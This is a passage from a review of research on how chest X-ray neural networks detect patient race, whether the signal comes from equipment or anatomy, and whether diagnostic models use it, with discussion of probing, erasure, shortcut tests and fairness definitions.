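To find out whether this came from the equipment, the researchers used Emory images from a single model of X-ray machine. They retrained the neural network on images that also had the same voltage, a similar exposure, or both. In the strictest test, they also limited the images to men aged 60 to 80 who had been admitted to the hospital, which left 5,718.

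| Emory images from one machine model | AUC, Black or White |
|---|---|
| No further restriction | 0.652 |
| Same voltage | 0.735 |
| Similar exposure | 0.662 |
| Same voltage and similar exposure | 0.618 |
| Both, and only male inpatients aged 60 to 80 | 0.686 |

If machine settings carried the signal, the AUC should have fallen towards 0.5 as the restrictions increased, but it did not. The rises and falls along the way mean little. The researchers trained and tested each version only once, so chance could have moved any AUC several points in either direction. With both settings fixed, for example, the same network had an AUC of 0.398 when separating Black patients from everyone else, which is worse than guessing.

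These restrictions don't remove all differences in imaging. Two machines of the same model can have different processing settings, and staff can still vary the distance, the patient's position and how much of the arms and background they include. A larger strip of dark background would shift the grey levels without any change in the patient.

Patients' bodies surely contribute too. On the unrestricted Emory images, the same method identified patients' sex with an AUC of 0.746, presumably because breast tissue and muscle change how much radiation gets through. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that body build still affects the counts. They trained separate networks for underweight, normal-weight, overweight and obese patients, and the AUCs for race ranged from 0.62 to 0.65, about the same as for all the Emory images together. This is evidence against body weight as the main cue, but not against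 build, which body-mass index measures only crudely.

The pattern of grey levels is also hard to interpret. Black patients' images had more pixels between levels 10 and 65, which include background, skin, muscle and some lung, and fewer between 170 and 190, which include bone. Denser bone should add bright pixels, but this pattern is not clear evidence against a difference in bone density, because the researchers divided every pixel by the image's highest value and multiplied by 255. One very bright spot, whether from dense bone, a pacemaker or a metal marker, can therefore darken the rest of the image. For example, a reading of 2,000 becomes 170 if the highest reading is 3,000, and 128 if it is 4,000.

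Researchers could isolate the effect of imaging practice more cleanly by X-raying a phantom, a plastic model of a chest that hospitals use to check equipment. If technicians X-rayed the same phantom on every ward, using their usual settings for an average adult, any difference between the images would come from the equipment or the staff. A program trained to predict race from grey levels in patients' X-rays could then score the phantom images. If its score for "Black" were higher on the wards that treat more Black patients, part of the signal would be coming from imaging practice.

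Grey levels account for only a small part of what networks can use. When Burns and colleagues trained networks on the full Emory images, the AUC was 0.99, whether or not voltage and exposure were fixed. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the grey levels' AUC of 0.69 puts the two groups 0.70 standard deviations apart, and an AUC of 0.99 puts them 3.29 apart. Reaching 0.99 would therefore take about 22 independent cues as strong as the grey levels. Accuracy also held up in the 2022 study's tests on a single type of equipment.

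### Race from hand-defined measurements

Radiomics goes beyond bare grey levels, but researchers, rather than a network, decide in advance which features to measure in a scan. Typical measurements are a tumour's volume, its roundness, and how abruptly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. The review *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* describes the hope that such features contain information that people cannot see or process systematically, but it treats reproducibility as an unsolved problem. A texture measurement can change with the scanner's settings even if the tissue is the same.

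*An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* tested whether race can be predicted from measurements of breast MRI scans. The researchers trained decision trees on 100 Black and 100 White patients and tested them on another 100 of each. The trees identified race correctly about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If the scores formed bell curves, 65 per cent accuracy would correspond to an AUC of about 0.71, close to the AUC for predicting race from grey levels in X-rays.

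Measurements of the whole breast, its dense tissue and the tumour predicted race about equally well. A signal that appears everywhere in the scan might come from the scanner, but it could also come from a trait that affects the whole breast. Some volume measurements also belong to more than one of the three sets, so similar results are not surprising. With 200 test patients, chance alone could move the accuracy by six or seven percentage points.

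Named measurements have an advantage over a network's internal features because a researcher can check which of them differ by race and whether each also differs between scanners. If a measurement changes when the same patient moves to another scanner, but is the same for Black and White patients on one scanner, it is likely an imaging cue.

### Removing parts of the image before training

If imaging practice carries the racial signal, preprocessing the images before training might remove it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* compared three ways of doing so. Masking blacks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle that contains the lungs. The third method adjusts contrast by dividing the image into tiles and spreading the grey levels in each tile more evenly, with a limit to keep it from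 amplifying noise.

The researchers trained networks to detect disease on 34,400 Boston X-rays, one per patient, prepared in each of these ways. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. They repeated the whole process five times, and the table gives the average AUCs.

| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Diagnosis, Boston | Diagnosis, Stanford |
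|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evening out contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

In Boston, none of the three methods made a real difference to race prediction, so the disease networks' features evidently carried the same modest amount of racial information with or without the shoulders and background. At Stanford, masking reduced race prediction the most but also made diagnosis noticeably worse. Cropping reduced race prediction less but barely harmed diagnosis, so the researchers recommend it. They suggest that masking creates abrupt artificial edges, which a network may use as a shortcut.

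Evening out the contrast did not affect race prediction at either hospital. The method removes much of the difference in brightness between images, so race prediction should have fallen if overall brightness had been the main racial cue in the disease networks.

Cropping may remove less racial information than the Stanford column suggests. A fall in race AUC only at Stanford can mean that the features contain less information about race there, or that the final layer had learned a rule that doesn't carry over. If the researchers trained that layer on Boston images, as the design implies, training a new one on Stanford images would show which is true. The race AUCs are also low to begin with. In the preprint of the 2022 study, the features of a network trained to detect disease predicted race with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. The later researchers had already taken several steps known to reduce bias,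 such as excluding side views and varying the training images, and they included Hispanic patients as a fourth group.

Reducing the racial information in the images did not reliably make diagnosis more equal. At Stanford, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 with no preparation, 0.068 with cropping and 0.079 with masking.

### Describing the differences in words

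*RadDiff* used a language-based tool to compare X-rays that a network had confidently classified as White or Asian. The tool works in rounds. A program captions 20 images from each set, and a language model uses the captions and images to propose differences between the sets. Another model then scores each proposal by its average match to all the images in the first set minus its average match to all those in the second. The best proposals go back to the language model, which refines them and zooms in on the relevant regions.

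The researchers attribute the non-biological confounders in their conclusion to how hospitals acquire images, but their own lists of differences give little support to this. Besides hernias and overinflated lungs, the White set had more fluid around the lungs, another sign of illness, and more implanted ports, which are used to give medicines. An appendix comparing White and Black patients' X-rays reports a similar mix, including fluid, hernias and enlarged hearts. Neither list includes exposure, brightness or type of machine, and the system was unlikely to find them because the researchers instructed the language model to act as a radiologist and, in the zooming stage, to focus on anatomical structures and disease.

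Age may explain several of the items. When the same system compared COVID-19 patients over 60 with those aged 40 or under, it described the older patients as having overinflated lungs with flattened diaphragms, which it also reported for the White set. In the Boston collection, White patients are on average 62.5 years old, Asian patients 58.8 and Black patients 54.5, according to Burns and colleagues. *RadDiff* balanced the groups by age and sex when comparing pneumonia patients, but not when comparing patients by race.

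Choosing only the most confident predictions makes this problem worse. Suppose the network relies entirely on the shape of the collarbone, and the shape it associates with White patients becomes more pronounced with age. The X-rays it most confidently classifies as White will then come from patients who are older, on average, than White patients overall, so they will show overinflated lungs more often, even though the network never used the lungs. The system would correctly report overinflation as a difference between the sets, and a reader could mistake it for the cause of the prediction.

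Some of the descriptions also conflict. The Asian list describes both normal lungs and a large mass in the right lung as more frequent. It also mentions breathing tubes and catheters more often, although the researchers present these devices as typical of the White set.

To establish that a feature causes the prediction, researchers need to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. They could digitally remove the port from an X-ray and run the network again, or compare its scores for White patients of the same age with and without a port. If the scores barely differed, ports would be a by-product of the selection. The *RadDiff* paper reports no such test, so its lists are best treated as suggestions for what to test.

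### Checking a dataset for hidden cues

Researchers can also look for hidden cues before they train a model. Drenkow and colleagues describe G-AUDIT, a tool that a team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built for this purpose. An earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found artefacts that people can hardly see.

The tool gives each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan, two scores. Utility is how much knowing the attribute helps predict the label, and detectability is how well a program can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut for a network. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin photographs from a cancer clinic, which often include a ruler for measuring tumours,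 and from a general clinic, where rulers are rare. A network can learn that a ruler means cancer, and it will then fail on a photograph a patient takes at home.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled as malignant or benign. Image height, image width and year of collection ranked as the riskiest attributes, with detectability scores between 0.86 and 0.89, even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions. The original size probably reflects the camera or clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable, at 0.42, but its utility was 0.000, so knowing it would not have helped a network tell malignant from benign lesions in this dataset. The researchers estimated that a network relying on the riskiest attributes could lose about 0.2 in AUC on images where those attributes no longer predict the disease.

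They did not test chest X-rays or race prediction, but the method would apply with race as the label and imaging conditions as the attributes. Learning which of two equally common races a patient belongs to provides one bit of information. If 75.9 per cent of White and 68.9 per cent of Black patients have front-to-back X-rays, learning the view provides only 0.004 bits about race. The view is therefore easy to detect but has little utility for predicting race. Researchers could do the same calculation for the machine model, ward, voltage, brightness window and time of day, which hospital files often record, and for combinations of them.

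The tool can only score recorded attributes. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert do not record how individual technicians position patients, so if positioning differs by race, an audit of these datasets would miss the difference.

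## Whether diagnostic models use the race information they encode

Many hospitals want networks that detect disease. The features these networks learn also predict race to some degree, so race could influence a diagnosis without anyone intending it. A network might then miss illness more often in some groups than in others.

### Ill patients whom a network calls healthy

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and four colleagues measured networks' underdiagnosis rate, which they defined as the share of patients with a finding whom the network labels "no finding". If a hospital used the network to decide whom doctors see first, these patients would be seen last. The researchers trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, and all three combined, a total of 707,626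 images of 129,819 patients.

Only the Boston collection came with race and insurance type. There, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the networks missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women. Groups with more missed illness also had fewer false alarms, so the networks were labelling these patients healthy too often rather than making more mistakes of every kind. The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and people over 80. But the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying.

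The labels may be biased. Nobody had checked whether the program that extracted them from radiologists' reports worked equally well for every group. If a radiologist overlooked pneumonia in a Black patient, the image is labeled "no finding", and a network that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

The study measured errors but did not test what caused them. The gap in errors between Black and white patients would appear if the networks recognised race and lowered Black patients' disease scores, but it would also appear if the networks ignored race and the Black patients with a finding were younger or less seriously ill.

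Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested the second possibility on the same patients as the 2022 race study. They set the cut-off so that their network labelled 20 per cent of all patients who had a finding as healthy. They then resampled the test images, drawing some more than once, so that the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease. The table shows how often the network labelled images with a finding as "no finding".

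| Test images | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Stanford, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Boston, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap disappeared at Stanford and nearly disappeared in Boston. Age is a likely reason, because the network's features placed younger patients closer to "no finding" and Black patients in these collections are several years younger on average than white patients. This wouldn't make the original gap harmless, since missing a Black woman's illness harms her even if the network would also have missed it in a white woman of the same age.

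Even in the resampled Boston images, the network detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 80 per cent of Black patients who had it, compared with 85 per cent of white patients who had it. Its false-positive rate was also lower for Black patients, at 16 per cent compared with 22 per cent. If the scores are normally distributed, both differences are consistent with Black patients' scores being about 0.2 standard deviations lower than white patients', whether or not they have fluid.

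Networks trained at Stanford and tested in Boston, or the reverse, had similar gaps. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the mix of test patients caused the gaps. The inference is weak for effusion, because the label is less common among Black than white patients in both hospitals' data. Training on either dataset could have led a network to give Black patients lower scores.

### What probing can show

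In their preprint, Gichoya and colleagues trained a new final layer to predict race from a disease network's frozen features, a method called probing. A successful probe shows that the features contain information about race, but the original final layer may not use it.

A probe's AUC for race doesn't show whether a diagnostic model uses race. Suppose a network has two internal features and its disease score is their sum. Suppose also that the first feature minus the second, which I'll call the race score, is higher for Black patients. A patient with features 3 and 1 and a patient with features 1 and 3 both have a disease score of 4, but their race scores are 2 and −2. A probe would read race perfectly from these features, yet race makes no difference to the diagnosis. If the disease score were the first feature alone, patients with higher race scores would also tend to get higher disease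 scores, but the probe's AUC would be the same.

Glocker and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict race from the features of a network that had never been trained on X-rays. They added a new layer for predicting race to each of four networks and tested them on Stanford images.

| Network under the new race layer | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
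| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, never trained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs is the right baseline because disease networks often start from one, as those in the 2022 study did, and its training included no X-rays or race labels. Any race information that a probe finds in its features was already in the images and was preserved by ordinary image processing. Only a higher AUC from the disease network would suggest that it had learned something about race from being trained to diagnose, and its AUC was not higher. The untrained network also preserved some of the signal, but it is too weak a baseline.

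The baseline does not rule out that the disease network uses race, because the network's final layer could use race information that the earlier layers only pass along. To test this, the researchers trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as before, which suggests that race adds little, although a network that already used race would gain nothing from the race labels either. The researchers also examined the directions in which the features vary most, and saw no obvious separation by race along the one that separates effusion from "no finding". The final scores for effusion did differ between Black and white patients by more than chance would explain. They concluded that they had no strong evidence that the network uses race, but that their methods could miss a weak effect.

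### Removing the race direction

Erasure is a more direct test, because it takes the race information away and measures what the diagnosis loses. Researchers average the features of Black patients and of white patients, and the difference between the two averages gives the race direction. If *u* is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each patient's list of features *x* with

*x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

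Researchers subtract the part of *x* that lies along *u*, retrain the final disease layer on what remains, and compare the new AUC with the original.

In the two-feature network, the race direction is (1, −1) divided by √2. Erasing it changes the patient's features from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. The race score falls from 2 to 0 and the disease score stays at 4, so the diagnosis doesn't change. In the network that used only the first feature, the same erasure would lower the patient's disease score from 3 to 2.

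Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied erasure to 230,697 Boston chest X-rays from 60,518 patients. They used six foundation models, which are large networks trained once on many images and then reused for many tasks. They trained a simple final layer on each model to detect ten findings, and erased 24 patient characteristics one at a time. The table gives averages for three of these characteristics.

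| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Loss in diagnostic AUC after erasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict from the features than race, but erasing it reduced performance about twelve times as much. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in patients' records explained about half of the variation in these losses, and how well the features encoded it explained almost nothing more. This makes sense, because information about heart failure helps a classifier detect fluid in the lungs, while information about a patient's sex helps little.

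Erasing race also did not make the models fairer. For each finding, the team measured the gap in diagnostic AUC between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups. The gap averaged 0.071 before erasure and 0.070 after. Erasing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat as well widened it to 0.079. Some of the gap is probably chance, since the measured AUCs of four groups would differ even if a model worked equally well for all of them, and the groups' AUCs averaged over the findings were similar, between 0.752 and 0.767.

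### How a small loss can hide a large gap

The AUC loss of 0.0015 suggests that the models barely need race information. Race could still affect who gets a correct diagnosis, because errors can shift from one group to another while the AUC barely changes.

In Glocker and colleagues' Boston data, for example, 16 per cent of Black patients' images carry the effusion label, compared with 27 per cent of white patients' images. If patients with effusion scored on average 1.5 standard deviations above those without, the AUC would be about 0.856. A final layer that made the best use of race to predict the labels would lower every Black patient's score by about 0.44 standard deviations (the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' odds is 0.66, which is divided by 1.5). If a fifth of the images were of Black patients, this would raise the AUC only to about 0.859. But at a cut-off that misses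 20 per cent of white patients with effusion, the network would miss 34 per cent of Black patients with effusion. Erasing race would lower the AUC by about 0.003 and remove a serious source of underdiagnosis.

The real shift, if there is one, is likely to be smaller, because the gap that remained after resampling fits an offset about half that size. Kim and colleagues also average over ten findings, and note that the link between race and disease in their data is concentrated in a few. Their average loss of 0.0015 could therefore include a much larger loss for one finding.

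Retraining the final layer after erasure can also hide how much the original layer relied on race. If age, build and beam direction are related to race, the new layer can recover some of the erased signal from them. Erasure also removes only the information that a weighted sum of the features can capture. A small neural network still predicted race from the erased features with an AUC of 0.91. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites similar evidence that traces of bias can survive this kind of projection. Kim and colleagues therefore tried a stronger, non-linear erasure on five characteristics, and race and sex still mattered least. They limit their claim to "linear use" in models with frozen features.

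In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured underdiagnosis itself. They trained small final networks on foundation-model features of Stanford X-rays and erased sex, race and age together. For two of the foundation models, the table shows how much higher the underdiagnosis rate was for two groups than for their comparison groups.

| Group and comparison | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
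|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, compared with the largest age group | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| Black, compared with White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

The gap for younger patients shrank every time the researchers repeated the experiment. The gap for Black patients halved with one model and barely changed with the other, and even the larger change could be due to chance, because they repeated each experiment only three times. Since they erased age along with race, and Black patients at Stanford are younger, any real improvement for Black patients might have come from erasing age. Erasure lowered diagnostic AUC by 0.01 to 0.02. An experiment that erased race alone and reported underdiagnosis at a fixed cut-off would be more informative about race than either audit.

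The audit examined a privacy risk. Someone with access to a model can sometimes work out whether a particular patient's scan was in its training data, and this might be easiest for patients whose race, sex or age the model encodes most clearly. Askari and Golnari found no such link in any of 72 tests on the Stanford data. The risk depended mainly on the model and how long they trained the final network, and erasing the demographic information did not change it.

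### Turning the race signal up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly a network encoded a patient characteristic, such as age, during training instead of removing the information afterwards. Their networks had two final layers, one predicting the disease and the other the characteristic. Both sent corrections back to the shared layers beneath them. The researchers multiplied the second layer's corrections by a number, which made the shared layers encode the characteristic more strongly if it was positive and discard it if it was negative. They trained the diagnostic network five times with each of 25 numbers, producing 125 versions.

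The researchers then compared the versions. If the networks that encode age most strongly also have the most unequal error rates across ages, age is acting as a shortcut. If the inequality stays the same however much age a network encodes, something else is causing it. They first tried this test on effusion in the NIH X-rays, where patients with effusion were about three years older than those without. The correlation between age encoding and inequality was 0.22. The test responded as it should when the researchers changed the strength of the shortcut. The correlation rose to 0.67 when they discarded images until the age gap was 11 years, and it was no longer significant when they balanced the ages.

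For race, they trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in Stanford X-rays of Black and white patients. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have more unequal errors, with a correlation of 0.47, far more than chance would produce. Some versions that encoded less race were fairer and just as accurate. This is the clearest evidence that race information can affect a diagnosis, although it comes from one condition at one hospital. The test detects a shortcut but does not measure how much harm it does. The test set had 3,818 patients, and if the share of Black patients was similar to that in Glocker and colleagues' Stanford sample, only about 300 of them were Black.

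The result doesn't contradict the small loss from erasure in Boston. Brown's team trained the whole network and measured differences in error rates, while Kim's team trained only a final layer on frozen features and measured overall AUC.

The same researchers also found a network for skin conditions that showed all the warning signs of a shortcut but did not use one. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and detected acne much less reliably in older patients. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age did not consistently change this gap. Acne may look different in older people, or the network may have had too few examples of it. An auditor who checked only for encoding and unequal errors would have wrongly concluded that the network used age as a shortcut.

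### Shortcut or shared signs

Suppose that erasing age from a network's features makes it worse at detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve and becomes more common with age. The network may have been guessing that older people have glaucoma, which would lead it to flag healthy old people and miss ill young ones. Alternatively, because ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, erasing age may also have erased some signs of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) calls the first explanation a shortcut and the second an overlap, and describes a test to tell them apart.

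The test pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predict who is ill. Sharma retrains the final layer on these patients, erases age and sex, and measures the loss of accuracy again. If the network had been using a shortcut, the loss should disappear. A loss caused by overlap should persist, because the overlap comes from the appearance of the disease itself. Removing any two directions lowers accuracy slightly, so Sharma subtracts the loss caused by a dummy erasure, which shuffles ages and sexes between patients. Sharma runs the procedure 20 times with different pairings.

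Sharma applied the test to six foundation models and three collections of eye photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex lowered the diagnostic AUC in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis, by as much as 0.09 for glaucoma in one small collection. After matching on both age and sex, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect. For enlarged hearts, a loss of 0.002 to 0.008 remained after matching on age alone, which an auditor might have mistaken for shared biology. That loss disappeared after matching on sex as well, so the models had been using sex as a shortcut.

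The test can detect overlaps, but it understates some of them. When Sharma shifted the features of patients with enlarged hearts by half a standard deviation along the age direction, so that the disease made them "look older" to the model, the loss after matching was 0.024. In eye photographs, the same change produced a loss of 0.125 before matching but 0.007 after, because the retrained layer rebuilt most of the erased signal from related features.

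Sharma also found that further training can strengthen a shortcut. Partly retraining one model on the small glaucoma collection barely changed its AUC but raised the correlation between age and glaucoma score in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Audits of frozen models, including the Boston one, may therefore miss shortcuts that appear once a hospital adapts the model to its own patients.

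The test covers only age and sex, since none of the three collections records race. A race version would use the Boston or Stanford X-rays and pair each patient who has effusion, for example, with a patient of the same recorded race, sex and age who does not. If erasing race then did not reduce performance, any earlier loss would have come from the model using race to estimate how likely a patient at that hospital was to have effusion. That shortcut could fail at a hospital where race and effusion are related differently.

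A loss that remained after matching would be harder to interpret. It would mean that the signs of the disease overlap with the cues that separate Black and white patients' scans. For age, a natural explanation is that ageing and the disease change the same tissue. For race, the overlap might come from untreated high blood pressure, which enlarges the heart, from bedside X-rays, which make it look larger, or from inherited anatomy. Researchers could match on beam direction and machine type to exclude some of these explanations, but the test would not show whether a bodily cue was inherited.

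A race version of Sharma's test would also need larger effects than the Boston average, because the loss of 0.0015 from erasing race is well below the 0.005 that the test can detect. Sensible starting points would be individual findings for which erasing race causes a larger loss, or an enlarged heart at Stanford, where Brown's team found the shortcut.

### The same scan with another race

Another approach is to alter the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. In *AI alignment in medical imaging*, published in August 2026, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues do this with a generative model. The model compresses an X-ray into a list of numbers and shifts them to make race hard to read from the list. It then produces a new X-ray from the shifted numbers and a chosen racial label. The researchers give a diagnostic network versions of the same patient's X-ray generated with different racial labels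 and use a statistical test to check whether its diagnoses differ. The method attempts to produce the pair of images that Veitch and colleagues' definition of counterfactual invariance requires, with race as the factor.

The altered images were convincing by the team's measures. A separate race classifier assigned them the intended label 89 to 94 per cent of the time, and a network trained to tell them from real X-rays had an AUC of at most 0.58. The researchers then tested 100 diagnostic networks on each of the Boston and Stanford collections. The test flagged about 96 per cent of the networks they classed as strongly dependent on race, but also about 15 per cent of those they classed as least dependent.

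These figures are weaker evidence about real X-rays than they seem. Nobody knows which diagnostic networks depend on race, so the team estimated it with the same generative model that the test uses, and a systematic error in that model could affect the estimate and the test in the same way. The team had independent correct answers only for artificial data, where the test caught 96 per cent of the dependent models and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the others.

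Effusion was again the exception. For each of the other four conditions, some networks were nearly unaffected by the racial label, but no effusion network was at either hospital. This fits the gap that remained in Glocker and colleagues' resampled images, and effusion is a sensible place to look for a real dependence on race. But the generative model might also have changed how much fluid appears in the image.

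That possibility is a general problem for the method. The model learns what distinguishes X-rays labelled "Black" from X-rays labelled "White", and the two groups of patients in these collections also differ in age and illness. Shifting the numbers until race can't be predicted from them may remove some information about age too, and adding the label "Black" may then produce a younger-looking chest. If the diagnostic network changes its answer, it may be responding correctly to the apparent difference in age. The researchers recommend that radiologists inspect the altered images, which would help catch changes in anatomy.

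Philosophers have a deeper objection, which would apply even if the images were perfect. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider the claim that Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. Judging this claim requires deciding what changes and what stays the same, such as whether a non-Latina Nora would have the same parents, accent and neighbourhood. Different choices can make the claim true or false, and they conclude that social categories often do not allow this kind of hypothetical change.

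The difficulty is greater for a scan. If race is a social status that affects where people live and how doctors treat them, a Black man who had been white all his life might have had his blood pressure treated earlier, and his heart might now be smaller, which would change his scan. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) similarly argues that when a social category changes, the features it influences should change with it. By that standard, the man's X-ray should be compared with one showing a healthier heart. But a diagnostic network should give a different answer for a healthier heart, so different answers would no longer be a sign of bias.

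*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) discusses the view of race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of separate attributes such as skin colour, neighbourhood and social position. On this view, it is unclear what changing "race" as a whole would mean. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) offers the partial answer of changing one attribute at a time. For example, experimenters who randomly assign names to job applications change only the employer's perception of the applicant's race, and the result is easy to interpret.

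Ma's team regard race as a social, political and legal construct and call the change they make to the images purely computational. They alter whatever makes a race classifier choose one label over another, so their test can show that a diagnosis depends on those cues, but not what the diagnosis would have been if the patient had been white. Changing named cues one at a time, such as the thickness of fat over the ribs, the brightness window or the beam direction, would be easier to interpret, and some of these changes don't need a generative model. For example, software can apply two brightness windows to the same raw X-ray, and any change in the diagnosis would then come from the processing alone.

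## Whether models should be made blind to race

If a diagnostic network may be using race, one remedy is to train it to remove information about race from its internal features, which existing methods can do at least partly. Critics argue that this can make diagnoses worse without making them fairer, and there is evidence on both sides.

### What blindness requires

Let *Z* stand for the features that a network computes from a scan, and *A* for the patient's recorded race. The features form a race-blind representation if the two are statistically independent:

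P(*Z* = *z* | *A* = *a*) = P(*Z* = *z*) for every list of features *z* and every racial group *a*

Someone who saw only the features would then learn nothing about the patient's race, and a probe trained to predict race from them would have an AUC of 0.5. Some papers call such features "demographically invariant", but they are not invariant in the earlier sense. A collarbone shape that predicted race equally well at every hospital would be an invariant feature in that sense, and a network that encoded it would not be blind to race.

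A looser version requires the features to be independent of race only among patients with the same diagnosis. The features can still reveal race if the illness is more common in one group. If fluid around the lungs is more common in white patients, for example, a feature that detects fluid is weak evidence that a patient is white.

Researchers also measure fairness in several ways:

| Measure | What it requires |
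|---|---|
| Equal flag rates | The network flags the same share of each group. |
| Equal error rates | The network misses the same share of ill patients in each group and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. |
| Calibration within groups | Of the patients who score 0.3, 30 per cent are ill, whatever their group. |
| Worst-group performance | The AUC, or another measure, is as high as possible for the group that the network serves worst. |

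A blind network flags the same share of patients in every group, because its features have the same distribution in each. Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 Black patients and 300 of its 1,000 white patients have fluid around the lungs. If the network flags 200 patients in each group, then at best it flags 100 healthy Black patients and misses 100 white patients who have fluid, a third of the white patients who are ill, while missing none of the ill Black patients. Flagging 300 in each group could remove the misses, but would produce 200 false alarms among Black patients. However many patients the network flags, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least 20 per cent, the difference between their disease rates.

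A less accurate network cannot escape the problem by spreading its errors evenly. If it flags a share *t* of ill patients and a share *f* of healthy patients in both groups, then in a group where a share *p* is ill, it flags

*f* + *p*(*t* − *f*)

If *p* differs between groups, these totals are equal only if *t* = *f*, in which case the network flags ill and healthy patients equally often and is useless. So where disease rates differ, a useful blind network has error rates that differ between groups.

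The looser version allows equal error rates but conflicts with calibration. Suppose that 80 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of healthy patients get a high score, whatever their race. At the same hospital, 80 ill and 180 healthy Black patients would score high, so 31 per cent of the Black patients with high scores would have fluid. Among white patients, 240 ill and 140 healthy would score high, so the figure would be 63 per cent. A doctor who read a high score as the same probability of fluid for both groups would be wrong about at least one of them.

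### The case against blindness

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that blindness is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A model whose features carry no information about group must flag every group equally often. Breast cancer is much more common in women than in men, so a classifier that flagged both equally often would be a bad one, and one that flags them at the right rates has features that reveal sex. The same holds for race wherever disease rates differ. This is a mathematical result, but how much it matters in practice depends on the size of the difference. In Glocker and colleagues' Boston data, 16 per cent of Black patients' images and 27 per cent of white patients' images carry the effusion label, so a perfectly blind network's error rates for the two groups would add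 up to at least 11 per cent.

Developers could avoid this problem by training on a sample in which every group has the same disease rate. Petersen and colleagues therefore also argue that patients who share a diagnosis may differ between groups. One label can cover several subtypes of a disease, and these may be more common in some groups than in others. Some groups may also be harder to diagnose, for example because more breast tissue or fat obscures the lungs. The network should then be less confident about patients in those groups, but both versions of blindness force its scores to have the same distribution in every group. How much this matters for race is uncertain, since they give no figures for racial differences in subtype or difficulty of diagnosis.

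Blind features also do not guarantee that a network treats similar patients alike. In the example with 200 flags per group, the network flags some healthy Black patients while it misses some white patients with fluid. To do so, it may have to use race information to process similar X-rays differently, even though the features it produces hide race. Blindness also depends on the patients, so a network whose features reveal nothing about race in Boston may reveal it at another hospital.

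Making models blind to race may not be necessary, because a network can encode race without using it, as the two-feature example in the discussion of probing shows. Developers can also equalise error rates by changing the cut-offs, without altering the features. Petersen and colleagues even see a possible benefit in encoding race. A network that learns its own description of patients could keep only the aspects of race or sex that matter for a diagnosis, on a continuous scale, and might serve mixed-race patients better than a rule based on fixed categories. They call this view highly idealised. They support it with Glocker and colleagues' finding that a disease network encodes much less about race than a network trained to predict race, but that finding doesn't show that the information the disease network kept was medically relevant.

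They accept that making a model blind to race can help, for example when a hospital has no diagnostic labels for adapting a network to its own patients. They also accept that a mild penalty on encoding race may help even where enforcing strict independence would be harmful.

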